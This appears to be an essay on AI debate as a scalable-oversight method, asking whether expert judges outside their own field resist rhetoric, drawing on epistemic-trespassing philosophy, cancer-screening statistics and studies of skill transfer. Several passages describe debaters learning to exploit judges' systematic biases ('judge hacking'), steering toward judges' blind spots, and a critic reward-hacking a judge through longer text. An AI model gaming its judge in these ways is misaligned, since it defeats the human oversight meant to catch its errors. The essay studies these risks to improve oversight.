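# Expert judges outside their field: how far expertise protects against rhetoric in debates that span several disciplines

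## Judges, fields and the argument to be tested

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* to get around a limit of ordinary human feedback, which works only when people can judge the result. People can see whether a robot has done a backflip even if they could not steer it through one, but they cannot see whether a proof thousands of pages long is sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would find it very hard to directly judge the full output of an AI agent working on its own.

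Many of the questions worth asking an advanced AI system draw on several disciplines, but a human expert usually knows only one. So it matters how well experts judge the parts of a debate that fall outside their field.

### How AI debate works

In the original version of the game, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner by a rule such as who said the most useful true thing. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and they left that claim for experiments to test.

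Counting primes shows how the game is supposed to work. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and the judge cannot check the total. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too, and Bob, the other debater, picks a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after enough rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge tests that number. Alice therefore cannot win with a false total against an opponent who plays well, even though the judge only adds, subtracts and checks a single case.

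A theorem supports this. With perfect debaters and a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. A judge who inspects answers directly can settle only questions in NP, those whose solutions can be checked quickly.

The prime example works because the dispute always narrows to a step the judge can check. This is not guaranteed with human judges and ordinary questions. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a lemma whose terms the judge does not understand, and hoped the debaters could reduce it to an inference simple enough for the judge to follow. They expected the idea to make readers uneasy.

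Developers can also use the judge's verdict as a training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a single model both as a generator that solved mathematics problems and as a critic that attacked the solutions. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on the verdicts of a judge that is itself an AI model. Here, a weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six votes went to the generator, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

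That arithmetic does not include whether the solution was right, so training reinforces whatever wins votes. In early runs without a word limit, the judge favoured longer text, and the critiques grew until the critic was winning on almost every problem. A word limit stopped this, and debate training with the limit did better than training without a critic.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both with non-expert human judges and found gains only from debate. They use the term "judge hacking" for the failure that worries people most here, in which an AI system learns to exploit its judge's biases.

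*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier that extends what a strong judge can do alone and magnifies a weak judge's biases, possibly with a threshold of ability between the two. Appointing an expert seems an obvious precaution because an expert seems likely to clear that threshold, but the expert's advantages come from knowing the field. An oncologist who judges a debate about tumours knows which objections are serious, can notice when a debater has left out a trial that everyone in the specialty has read, and will not be impressed by technical vocabulary they use every day.

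### Fields, experts and questions that straddle them

A field is a set of questions together with the evidence and skills needed to answer them. This definition follows *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018), a philosophical paper on people who pass judgment outside their own field. A field can be much narrower than a university department. For example, the treatment of one kind of cancer might be a field, and a specialist in another kind might be outside it.

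An expert has enough of a field's evidence and skills to answer its questions reliably. This definition doesn't depend on credentials or require an expert to be right about everything. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, though many of Newton's views were mistaken. Experts are also well placed to see which of their field's questions are still open. A layperson has no expertise in any field that the question draws on. An out-of-field expert is an expert in one field who is judging a question that belongs to another, so the same person can be an expert on one question and an out-of-field expert on the next.

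Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields, and gives the example of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Irving and Askell had similar questions in mind for AI. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, can require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and they expected some questions to need more specialties than any one person has. An AI debate over a hybridized question is a cross-field debate.

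### Accuracy and the pull of presentation

Rhetoric is any feature of an argument that moves a judge without bearing on whether the conclusion is true. Counting a judge's correct verdicts does not measure the judge's resistance to rhetoric.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that separates the two. They generated 68 AI debates about detective puzzles with known solutions. In each debate one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to add one of four kinds of rhetoric: anchoring (exploiting the influence of whatever the judge hears first), logical fallacies, empty jargon, or length. The side accusing the real culprit received the rhetoric in half of the rewritten debates, and the other side received it in the rest. Each of 369 lay participants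 judged one debate. On average the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that received it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

That number is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it had the rhetoric and how often they chose it when its opponent did. It probably overstates the effect of rhetoric picked at random, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction. The lengthened arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so that part of the manipulation wasn't purely rhetorical. The experiment was too small to confirm an effect for any of the four kinds on its own, but its design measures the right thing.

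Overall accuracy does not measure this shift. A judge who decides by tossing a coin is right half the time, and rhetoric has no effect on the verdicts. Another judge might pick the true side in 60% of plainly argued debates, 70% when the true side has the better rhetoric and 50% when the false side has it. If each side has the better rhetoric equally often, this judge is still right 60% of the time. An experimenter who recorded only overall accuracy would conclude that presentation made no difference.

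A judge who decides by coin toss is safer for training debaters than one who makes systematic errors. Random errors average out over many verdicts, so debaters learn nothing from them. Systematic errors recur in the same direction on the same kind of case, so a debater can learn to cause them. An expert judging outside their field could become either kind of judge, and a drop in accuracy is not enough to determine which.

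### An oncologist judges a screening test

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to adopt a screening test for a cancer in people without symptoms. Two AI systems debate the decision, one arguing for the test and the other against it, and the hospital asks an oncologist to judge. The question spans three fields. Oncology covers how the cancer grows and how well early treatment works, statistics covers whether the trial data show a benefit, and health economics covers whether the benefit justifies the cost.

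The advocate begins with five-year survival, which was 0% among patients whose cancer was found through symptoms and 100% among those whose cancer was found by the test. Both figures are true, but together they provide no evidence that the test saves lives.

The worked case comes from *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012). Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. In this case, a group of patients will all die of their cancer at 70, whatever anyone does. If doctors diagnose them from symptoms at 67, each lives three more years and five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60, each lives ten more years after diagnosis and five-year survival is 100%. The rate rises only because the diagnosis comes seven years earlier, and no patient lives longer. This distortion is called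 lead-time bias.

Mortality rates do not have this problem. A mortality rate is the number of deaths from the cancer divided by the number of people in the study, diagnosed or not, so the date of diagnosis does not affect it. In the example, the rate would be the same with or without screening. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, an explainer on screening statistics, therefore treats a randomized trial that shows fewer cancer deaths as the only reliable proof that a screening test reduces them.

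The survival figures therefore work as rhetoric, even though they contain no falsehood and look like data. A rule against lying would not prohibit the advocate's opening. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it.

Debate is supposed to deal with this bias because the opponent can name it. But the advocate might reply that the gain in survival is far larger than any plausible lead time, or that the test also finds more cancers at an early stage. The first reply might be sound or unsound, depending on how slowly the cancer grows and how the researchers estimated its growth. The second fails for a reason related to lead time. Screening finds some cancers that would never have progressed, which statisticians call overdiagnosis, and these patients also raise the survival rate. In an example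 from Wegwarth and colleagues, 400 of 1,000 patients are alive after five years, so survival is 40%. Adding 2,000 people with harmless cancers makes it 2,400 of 3,000, or 80%, with the same 600 deaths. The oncologist has to decide which debater is right about a question that is mostly statistics and partly oncology.

Doctors can be misled by survival figures. In the National Cancer Institute explainer, Donald Berry, a biostatistician, recalls a "brilliant oncologist" who was sure that mammography was very effective because patients who once died within five years were now returning after fifteen. Berry replied that lead-time bias could account for the whole difference. Surveys provide stronger evidence than this anecdote. Wegwarth and colleagues questioned 412 American primary care physicians, of whom 76% took better survival as proof that screening saves lives, nearly as many as the 81%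 who said the same of lower mortality. Gigerenzer (2013) reports that only two of 65 German specialists in internal medicine could explain lead-time bias. When these doctors saw a screening benefit as mortality rates, 5% judged the screening effective, and when they saw the same benefit as survival rates, 78% did. None of these samples consisted of oncologists, who may do better, but the results make it believable that a capable doctor judging a debate could miss the flaw.

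A judge who understood the statistics would still have to assess the economics. By the National Cancer Institute's figures, more than 1,300 women in their fifties need mammograms to save one life. Whether that is a good use of a hospital's budget depends on what the same money would buy elsewhere, which oncologists do not study professionally.

Hospitals and health services face decisions of this kind. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, summarises an English trial of about 142,000 people in which annual blood tests for many cancers at once did not significantly reduce late-stage diagnoses. Even a significant reduction would have left a judge with a statistical question about what it meant for survival, because the result counted late-stage diagnoses rather than deaths.

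### The argument

The case against relying on a single expert judge has four premises.

1. An expert's advantage ends near the edge of the field. The oncologist beats a layperson on tumour biology, and does little better on lead-time bias or cost-effectiveness.
2. Experts do not reliably notice the edge. Oncologists quote survival rates all the time, so a claim about five-year survival feels like a question in oncology even when the thing that decides it is statistical.
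3. Beyond the edge, presentation sways experts about as much as it sways laypeople.
4. In a cross-field debate, a debater can rest the case on steps beyond any one judge's edge. The advocate can get every fact about the cancer right and put all the weight on the survival figures. If the hospital replaces the oncologist with a statistician, the advocate can shift the weight to biology or to costs.

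If all four hold, a single expert judge may be as exposed to rhetoric as a layperson, whatever the expert's standing at home.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. An oncologist who could tell when a claim had left oncology might refuse to rule on it or call in a statistician, which would limit the damage from the missing knowledge. An oncologist who could not tell, but who did not respond to presentation, would err more like the coin-tosser, and debaters in training would find little to exploit. If debaters could not choose which steps their case relied on, it would usually rely partly on steps the oncologist could check.

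The fourth premise doesn't require an AI system to look for its judge's blind spots deliberately, because training on verdicts could lead it to them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes a similar point about debate, that trained debaters may steer toward questions quite unlike the ones people normally meet. A judge who errs on a tiny share of ordinary questions could then err on most of the questions that come up in these debates.

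Irving and Askell accepted that expertise often fails to carry over from one domain to another, but they thought the ability to judge an argument might carry over even when knowledge does not. If it does, a middle step in the argument tested here fails, because the oncologist keeps an ability that a layperson lacks, even in a dispute about lead times.

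## What is wrong with judging outside one's field

Ballantyne calls judging outside one's field "epistemic trespassing", and he is much less hopeful than Irving and Askell that good judgment carries over from one field to another. One of his main examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no such benefits, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Another is Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist who, according to philosophers of religion, attacks straw men when he writes about religion.

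Most trespassing is harder to spot because so many questions are hybridized, meaning that they span more than one field. Philosophers used to treat free will as a conceptual problem and tested their theories on imaginary cases. Then neuroscientists and psychologists ran experiments that seemed to bear on it. A metaphysician who kept confidently answering the same question, "Are we free?", was now trespassing, because they were ignoring much of the evidence.

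### Ballantyne's argument

Expertise consists of evidence and skills, so someone outside a field can lack its evidence, its skills, or both. In the screening debate, a statistician who usually analyses crop trials has the skills to interpret the mortality data but has never seen them. The oncologist may have read every trial and still misunderstand the survival figures. On cost-effectiveness, the oncologist probably lacks both the evidence and the skills.

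According to Ballantyne's principle, experts have a reason to lower their confidence in a claim they accept if they realize that they lack another field's evidence about it or the skills to weigh that evidence. The exception is when they have reason to accept a defence, meaning a fact which shows that they haven't broken any norm of good judgment. Philosophers call the expert's realization higher-order evidence. It shows the oncologist that they have too little basis for their opinion of the screening test, but not whether the test works.

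He leaves open how far confidence should fall. He thinks that quite often trespassers should either learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or stop holding confident answers to hybridized questions. He does not object to people investigating questions beyond their competence.

An expert might reply that their own field's methods are good enough. A mechanic who has run a fairly reliable five-minute test on an engine can ignore a second test that takes hours, without knowing what it would have shown. Ballantyne answers that trespassers differ from the mechanic because they know the question is hybridized, and so have reason to doubt that one field's resources are sufficient. This inference seems hasty, because he also describes hybridized questions as ones that experts in different fields could each try to answer with their own resources,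 and some of those fields may have a test like the mechanic's. A statistician with a large randomized trial of screening that counted deaths can say whether screening reduced deaths while knowing very little about tumours. Experts who know that a question is hybridized therefore have reason to ask what they are missing, but sometimes they will find that it is not much.

### The three defences

Trespassers might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this for astrology. Astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he feels free to ignore them. But an outsider needs a good reason to dismiss a field, and getting one usually means learning the field or asking someone who has. People are also quick to dismiss research they don't do themselves. Many philosophers have told Ballantyne that the Gettier problem, a famous puzzle in his own subfield about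 what knowledge is, was a complete waste of time. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that even the astrology example convinces only people who already think astrology is empty, and that someone could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way.

They might instead say that their own field's evidence settles the question. Ballantyne replies that if it did, the experts would probably have stopped arguing. This is reasonable for academic disputes, but in AI debate one system has to oppose the other whatever the truth is, so their continued disagreement is no evidence that the question is open. An oncologist's evidence could also occasionally be conclusive. If no treatment for a cancer lengthened anyone's life at any stage, finding it early could not save patients, whatever the survival statistics showed.

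The most common defence of judging outside one's field is probably that skills transfer. Dawkins suggests that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists like him would lack. Ballantyne thinks psychological experiments on transfer give little support to this confidence, and his other objections don't depend on them. Outsiders have no track record in the new field. If a classically trained pianist claims to play bebop without having studied jazz, the sensible response is to ask for a performance. General habits such as considering both sides also need background knowledge, because someone who doesn't know a field can't easily think of alternative explanations. Even if all their skills transferred, outsiders would still lack the field's evidence.

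These objections are weaker against a debate judge than against Pauling. The debaters supply evidence, and each has a reason to supply whatever the other left out. Developers can also test the judge on out-of-field debates with known answers and count the correct verdicts. But a judge can't tell what both debaters have omitted, and a good record on ordinary questions may not extend to the stranger ones that trained debaters might steer toward.

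Another problem with Ballantyne's principle, which DiPaolo (2022) points out, is that it gives a reason for modesty only to people who recognize that they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently didn't. Ballantyne expects this to be common, citing the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who lack knowledge of a subject tend not to know that they lack it. DiPaolo wants an explanation of what is wrong with trespassing that applies even when trespassers don't acknowledge it, and in which their expertise plays a part. DiPaolo's answer is that they abuse the authority of an expert. This fits the hospital's case well, since managers may give the verdict extra weight because it came from an oncologist, even if the oncologist was guessing about the statistics.

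Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they shouldn't do it alone. If a colleague from the other field tries out an answer and tells the trespasser that it sounds right, the answer becomes more reasonable to hold. He compares this to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land. He admits that a trespasser still may not be able to tell whether the colleague represents the field well or disagrees with better-qualified people in it.

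An AI debater is a bit like this colleague, since it may be much better at statistics than the oncologist and can explain the statistics on request. But the colleague's approval is useful because the colleague would have objected to a bad answer, while a debater will endorse a bad answer if that helps it win.

### What the critics say

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they think a justified trespasser also needs what they call the guardrails, a sense of whom to defer to and how much, which includes taking the shape of a field's debates seriously and being cautious about dissent. This sense is mostly know-how that comes from long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack it.

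A debate format could make this problem worse. Each side gets a turn, so a question that statisticians settled long ago can seem still open. A statistician would recognize the argument that better survival proves a benefit as an old mistake. An oncologist who doesn't know this hears two fluent arguments and may settle on a position between them.

Other philosophers defend much more boundary crossing, arguing that fields overlap and that competence in one often brings some competence in its neighbours. An oncologist who reads trial reports picks up some statistics, and could properly object if a statistician assumed that every tumour grows at the same rate. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) allows for this by defining trespassing more narrowly, as reaching a conclusion on a question outside one's competence through one's own assessment of the evidence.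 Experts can therefore question or accept a neighbour's conclusion without trespassing. This seems like the right place to draw the line, but it doesn't help debate judges, because their whole job is to reach a conclusion.

Levy mainly argues against the hope that laypeople can work out which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five signs to look for: who argues better, whom other experts agree with, how people qualified to judge expertise rate them, what interests or biases they have, and whose past claims have held up. Levy thinks people use these signs to extend trust they already have to new sources, and that applying them without any prior trust would take expertise that laypeople lack. In his view, a layperson's attempt to do so is at least as unreliable as epistemic trespassing.

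The problem looks worse when the disagreeing experts are two AI debaters. If they are copies of one model, they have the same credentials, history and interest in winning, so the judge can only go by who argues better. Levy thinks that arguing better shows rhetorical skill and familiarity with the issues rather than real expertise, and he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't good at debating. Matching a model against itself should at least prevent that mismatch, though one side may still have more persuasive material.

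Levy also concedes, in debate's favor, that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the two sides agree on. If both AI systems accept that the screening trial counted late-stage diagnoses and not deaths, the oncologist doesn't have to establish that.

The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who decides where a field's boundaries are. Dawkins had been writing mainly about religion for at least a decade, so it isn't obvious that he was still an outsider, or that the subject belongs to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists. Smith thinks that communities of experts largely certify themselves, and that some of them are squatters who occupy a field without the expertise they claim. His example is "freshwater" macroeconomics, a school whose models,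 in his view, bore little resemblance to reality while its members cited one another and won Nobel Prizes. Outsiders can break such a consensus, and they can also bring new ideas. Smith cites a study of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters in which each group was better at finding novel ways to make safety gear more comfortable for the other groups than for its own.

In *Friend or Foe?*, Pavličić, Dimitrijević and colleagues (2024) similarly credit trespassers with some of the major discoveries in science. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (2020) adds that the duties of outside experts depend on the question, and that conduct that would be irresponsible in a debate about vaccination may have been obligatory in one about the coronavirus.

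These are good reasons not to ban trespassing, but most of the benefits come from outsiders who propose something that other people can test. A carpenter's bad idea for a knee pad does very little harm. A debate judge proposes nothing, and there may be nobody to catch the judge's mistakes. Smith's question about boundaries is harder to dismiss. Levy gives the example of the Covid lockdowns, where economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring indirect harms to health, and people disagreed about which experts should take precedence. Whoever appoints a judge for such a debate has already taken a position on part of the dispute.

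### Experts who say that they are outside their field

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes a more modest rule. Experts who testify outside their field should make clear that they aren't speaking as experts if listeners might think they are. Gerken imagines a specialist in atmospheric composition who is asked about marine life during an interview on global warming. She can answer, but she should add that this isn't her area. His later paper, *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), argues that testimony outside one's field can seriously hamper joint scientific work but may also benefit it.

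*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) argues that a disclaimer is enough when experts speak outside their field in a television interview, but not when they do so in court. Satta's main case is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face during an attempted escape in 1988. Weeks was charged with attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death, and saliva does not transmit HIV. Four people testified as experts on the virus. The prosecution's witnesses included a psychologist who had read some of the literature and an orthopaedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own, and both said that spitting could infect someone. An infectious disease physician, also for the prosecution, put the possibility at "low but certainly not zero". The only witness with an active HIV research programme testified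 for the defence that nobody had ever shown transmission by saliva. The jury convicted Weeks, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the jurors had chosen to believe the other witnesses.

A disclaimer from the surgeon might not have helped much. Jurors sit through hours of testimony, and Satta thinks they will remember that the court presented someone as an expert more easily than which sentence came with a caveat. The rules of evidence are also supposed to keep out unqualified opinions, so jurors who know this can reasonably take the judge's decision to allow the testimony as a sign that the witness is qualified. Satta concludes that expert witnesses shouldn't make claims outside their field, even with a disclaimer.

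Satta treats trespassing as a matter of degree. Subtle trespassers come from a related field and are still more reliable than a layperson, while egregious trespassers are not. Anyone arguing against a single expert judge, such as the oncologist, therefore has to show that the judge is an egregious trespasser on the steps that decide the debate, not just worse than a statistician at statistics.

Under Gerken's rule, a debate judge would attach a note to the verdict, such as "for the test, but this depended on a statistical point that I'm not qualified to assess". The hospital could use that note. A training process that records only who won would discard it, a more complete loss than the forgetting Satta expects from jurors.

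### A judge who has to answer

Pauling could have kept quiet about vitamin C, but the oncologist has to give a verdict because the hospital has asked for one. Institutions already ask people to judge outside their field. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article by critics of Canada's guidelines on breast screening, objects that nephrologists (kidney specialists) chaired the national guideline panel in both 2011 and 2018. No breast surgeon, radiologist, pathologist or oncologist sat on the teams involved, and specialists contributed mainly through an emailed form. The article classes this as epistemic trespassing. If it was, whoever appointed the panel seems to bear much of the responsibility.

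Being assigned the question removes one of Ballantyne's objections. He criticizes confident belief, and a judge can give a verdict without being confident in it, much as a doctor can choose a treatment while unsure of the diagnosis. A judge who does this breaks no norm by answering. But the hospital still acts on the answer, even when it is a guess.

Ballantyne's remedy of lower confidence often doesn't change such a verdict. Suppose the oncologist is 90% sure that the advocate of screening is right, then remembers that the question is partly statistical and drops to 60%. If the rule is to pick the likelier side, the advocate still wins. Modesty changes the verdict only if it lowers the judge's confidence below the level the decision requires, and that confidence shouldn't fall below 50% without some reason to favour the other side.

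Discounting can change the outcome when a decision requires more than 50% confidence. If a hospital adopts a test only when the judge is at least 80% sure that it's worthwhile, the drop from 90% to 60% reverses the decision. Criminal trials also require high confidence, and jurors who had properly discounted the psychologist and the surgeon might have found reasonable doubt about Weeks's guilt. The drawback is that the side defending the status quo wins whenever the judge can't follow the argument, so an AI system arguing against the test could win by making the debate confusing.

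Lower confidence also helps when the judge reports a probability instead of a winner. Suppose an oncologist judging out-of-field debates picks the right side 60% of the time, and the hospital scores each report by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the chosen side is right, 0 if it is wrong). Always claiming 90% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Claiming 60% gives 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, which is much better than claiming 90% and slightly worse than claiming 60%.

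The effect on training is less clear. If each debater's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to its side, the drop from 90% to 60% cuts the winner's lead from 0.8 to 0.2. But if the judge shrinks every verdict in the same proportion, the same side still wins, by a smaller margin. To change what the debaters learn, the judge would have to be modest selectively, staying confident when a debate depends on oncology and moving toward 50% when it depends on something else. A debater with a strong case in oncology would then have a reason to keep the argument there, but its opponent would have a reason to move it. A debater that expects to get 10% on the oncology can shift the dispute to statistics and get 40%. Selective modesty also requires the judge to notice when the debate has left oncology, and part of the case against a single expert judge is that the judge doesn't notice this.

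The other remedy is to answer a narrower question. Ballantyne considers metaphysicians who set aside whether people are free and judge only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. This question is hybridized too, although it sounds like pure metaphysics, because experimental philosophers study the intuitions on which the arguments rely and philosophers of science study what a law of nature is.

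The screening debate has the same problem. The oncologist might rule only on whether the gain in survival is larger than the lead time could explain, rather than on whether the hospital should adopt the test, but that question is still partly statistical. Some narrower questions belong to oncology alone, such as whether a certain kind of tumour usually spreads before it causes symptoms, but answering one may not help settle the main dispute. Splitting a hybridized question is not guaranteed to reach a step that the judge can check, as it is in the prime-counting game, and the debaters have a lot of influence over how the question is split.

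Ballantyne does allow experts to make conditional claims, which he treats as part of their own field. The oncologist could say that if the trial shows fewer deaths, the benefit is large enough to justify the harms of treatment. This is honest and may be useful, but the debaters disagree about what the trial shows, so the hospital would need someone else to judge whether it shows fewer deaths.

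## How much competence carries over to another field

One way to measure what experts lose outside their field is to ask people inside and outside it the same hard questions. Rein and colleagues (2023) did this with *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers mostly use to test AI models.

People who had PhDs in these sciences, or were working toward them, wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Another expert in the same field tried each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the revised version. Then three people with similar qualifications in other fields tried it. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

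The in-field experts got 65% right, or 74% discounting mistakes they recognized afterwards. The out-of-field experts got 34%, and guessing would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the four options, the in-field experts knew roughly 53% of the answers and the out-of-field experts roughly 12%.

This seems to support the first premise of the case against a single expert judge, that an expert's advantage ends near the edge of the field. But Rein and colleagues wanted questions that outsiders couldn't answer by searching, and paid the writers bonuses when outsiders failed, so the gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary questions. They also tested no laypeople, so the outsiders' score of nine points above chance might be much better than a layperson's or no better at all. And the outsiders worked alone, whereas a debate judge hears somebody argue for the right answer.

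### Why skills often stay behind

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a skill in a new setting. Near transfer is between similar settings, as when an oncologist who has read many trials of lung cancer drugs reads one about breast cancer. Far transfer is between settings that seem to have little in common, such as treating tumours and pricing a screening programme.

Psychologists have disagreed for about a century over whether people apply what they learn in very different settings, which is called far transfer. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), attribute the disagreement to experiments that weren't comparable. They sort the experiments along nine dimensions, of which three describe what people carry over, including how much they have to remember for themselves, and six describe how different the new setting is, including its subject, its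 purpose and how much time has passed. They think it is misguided to estimate one number for the size of far transfer. If they are right, how much of an oncologist's skill carries over to statistics has no general answer, because it depends on the skill and the task.

People can know something that would help them solve a problem and still not think to use it. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had first read a story about a general who could not send his whole army down any one road to a fortress, so he sent small groups down many roads to arrive together. Most of these people didn't think to use the story, but most solved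 the problem when the experimenters hinted that it might help.

This is somewhat encouraging for AI debate. An oncologist may know that comparing two groups of patients is unfair if doctors diagnosed one group earlier, but not think of it when looking at a survival table. One debater can supply that hint. But the other can supply hints too, including analogies that don't fit, and an expert from another field may not see why they don't.

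Ballantyne raises the problem that general habits need background knowledge, and hints don't necessarily fix it. "Investigate anything surprising" is sensible advice for any scientist, but someone who doesn't know what results to expect won't be surprised by the wrong ones. So a person could fully retain a general skill in another field but lack the knowledge to use it there.

### Psychologists outside their specialty

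In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) tried to separate general skills from specialist ones. They recruited four professors who studied memory, six professors of social or developmental psychology who had done little or no work on memory, and 30 undergraduates.

Everyone had up to 40 minutes to test two theories of the spacing effect, which is that people remember things better when they spread out their practice. According to the context theory, people associate what they learn with their surroundings and mood, so spreading out practice ties a memory to more varied contexts, one of which is more likely to match the context of the test. According to the other theory, the mind uses the gaps between repetitions to predict how long it will need something, so it forgets closely repeated items sooner.

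The participants designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the delay before the test, and the computer generated results. Schunn and Anderson had programmed it so that changing the context between study sessions made no difference to memory, which meant the context theory was wrong.

They split the undergraduates by their scores on a mathematics admissions test. Some of the results were:

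| | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher maths scores | Undergraduates, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Judged at least one theory purely on opinion | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Average share of variables whose effects they described correctly | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment in which the memory test was far too easy or too hard | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

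The top two rows measure general scientific skills. Across all ten that Schunn and Anderson scored, the social and developmental psychologists, who were working outside their specialty, matched the memory specialists and did far better than the undergraduates. They were also much better than the undergraduates at recognizing when two variables interacted and at ignoring random noise.

The skill in the bottom row depends on knowing which settings make a memory test too easy or too hard. The differences in that row are small enough to be chance, but the overall pattern for specialist skills was clear. The memory specialists were well ahead, and the other psychologists did no better than the undergraduates. For example, the specialists tended to vary the type of memory test because they knew that findings often change with it, while the others had no particular reason to do so.

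All four memory specialists worked out that the context theory was wrong, but far fewer of the other participants did. This is the most worrying result for anyone hoping to use a judge from outside the field, because the social and developmental psychologists had good scientific habits and still often missed the right answer. Their habits were of some use, though. The simulated results also contained some problems for the other theory, and the professors noticed these more often than the undergraduates, who tended to accept the theory.

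The professors were all psychologists, and the groups were tiny. Schunn and Anderson argue that memory researchers and social psychologists are further apart than they look, since they go to different conferences and use different theories and many different methods. Still, they share some training in data analysis. A social psychologist judging a dispute about memory seems closer to their own field than an oncologist judging one about health economics.

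Two earlier experiments summarised by Schunn and Anderson suggest that distance from one's own field matters a lot. Schraagen (1993) asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with other colas. Psychologists from outside sensory psychology planned their studies as systematically as the specialists did, but other specialists judged their plans much worse, mainly because the plans would have run into practical problems.

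Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked people how they would raise crop production if they were the Soviet minister of agriculture. Soviet specialists and political scientists who worked on other regions both spent a long time working out what the problem was before proposing solutions, but only the specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. Chemistry professors performed no differently from undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. A debate judge in that position would be no more useful than one who lacked the skills too.

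### Historians reading outside their period

The evidence from historians is more favourable. In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight able high school students to think aloud while reading documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War. Four of the historians specialised in American history, and the others included a medievalist and an expert on Japan.

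The out-of-field historians knew few of the facts about the period. In an article for the American Historical Association (1992), Wineburg reports that they averaged 35% on a short quiz with questions such as "What was Fort Ticonderoga?" Two of the students scored higher than one of the historians.

The historians still read the documents differently from the students. They checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. When the medievalist read a letter from a colonial leader about the battle, he noticed that it blamed the British government while professing loyalty to the king, and that it was meant to win over readers in England. Most of the students read the documents simply for information.

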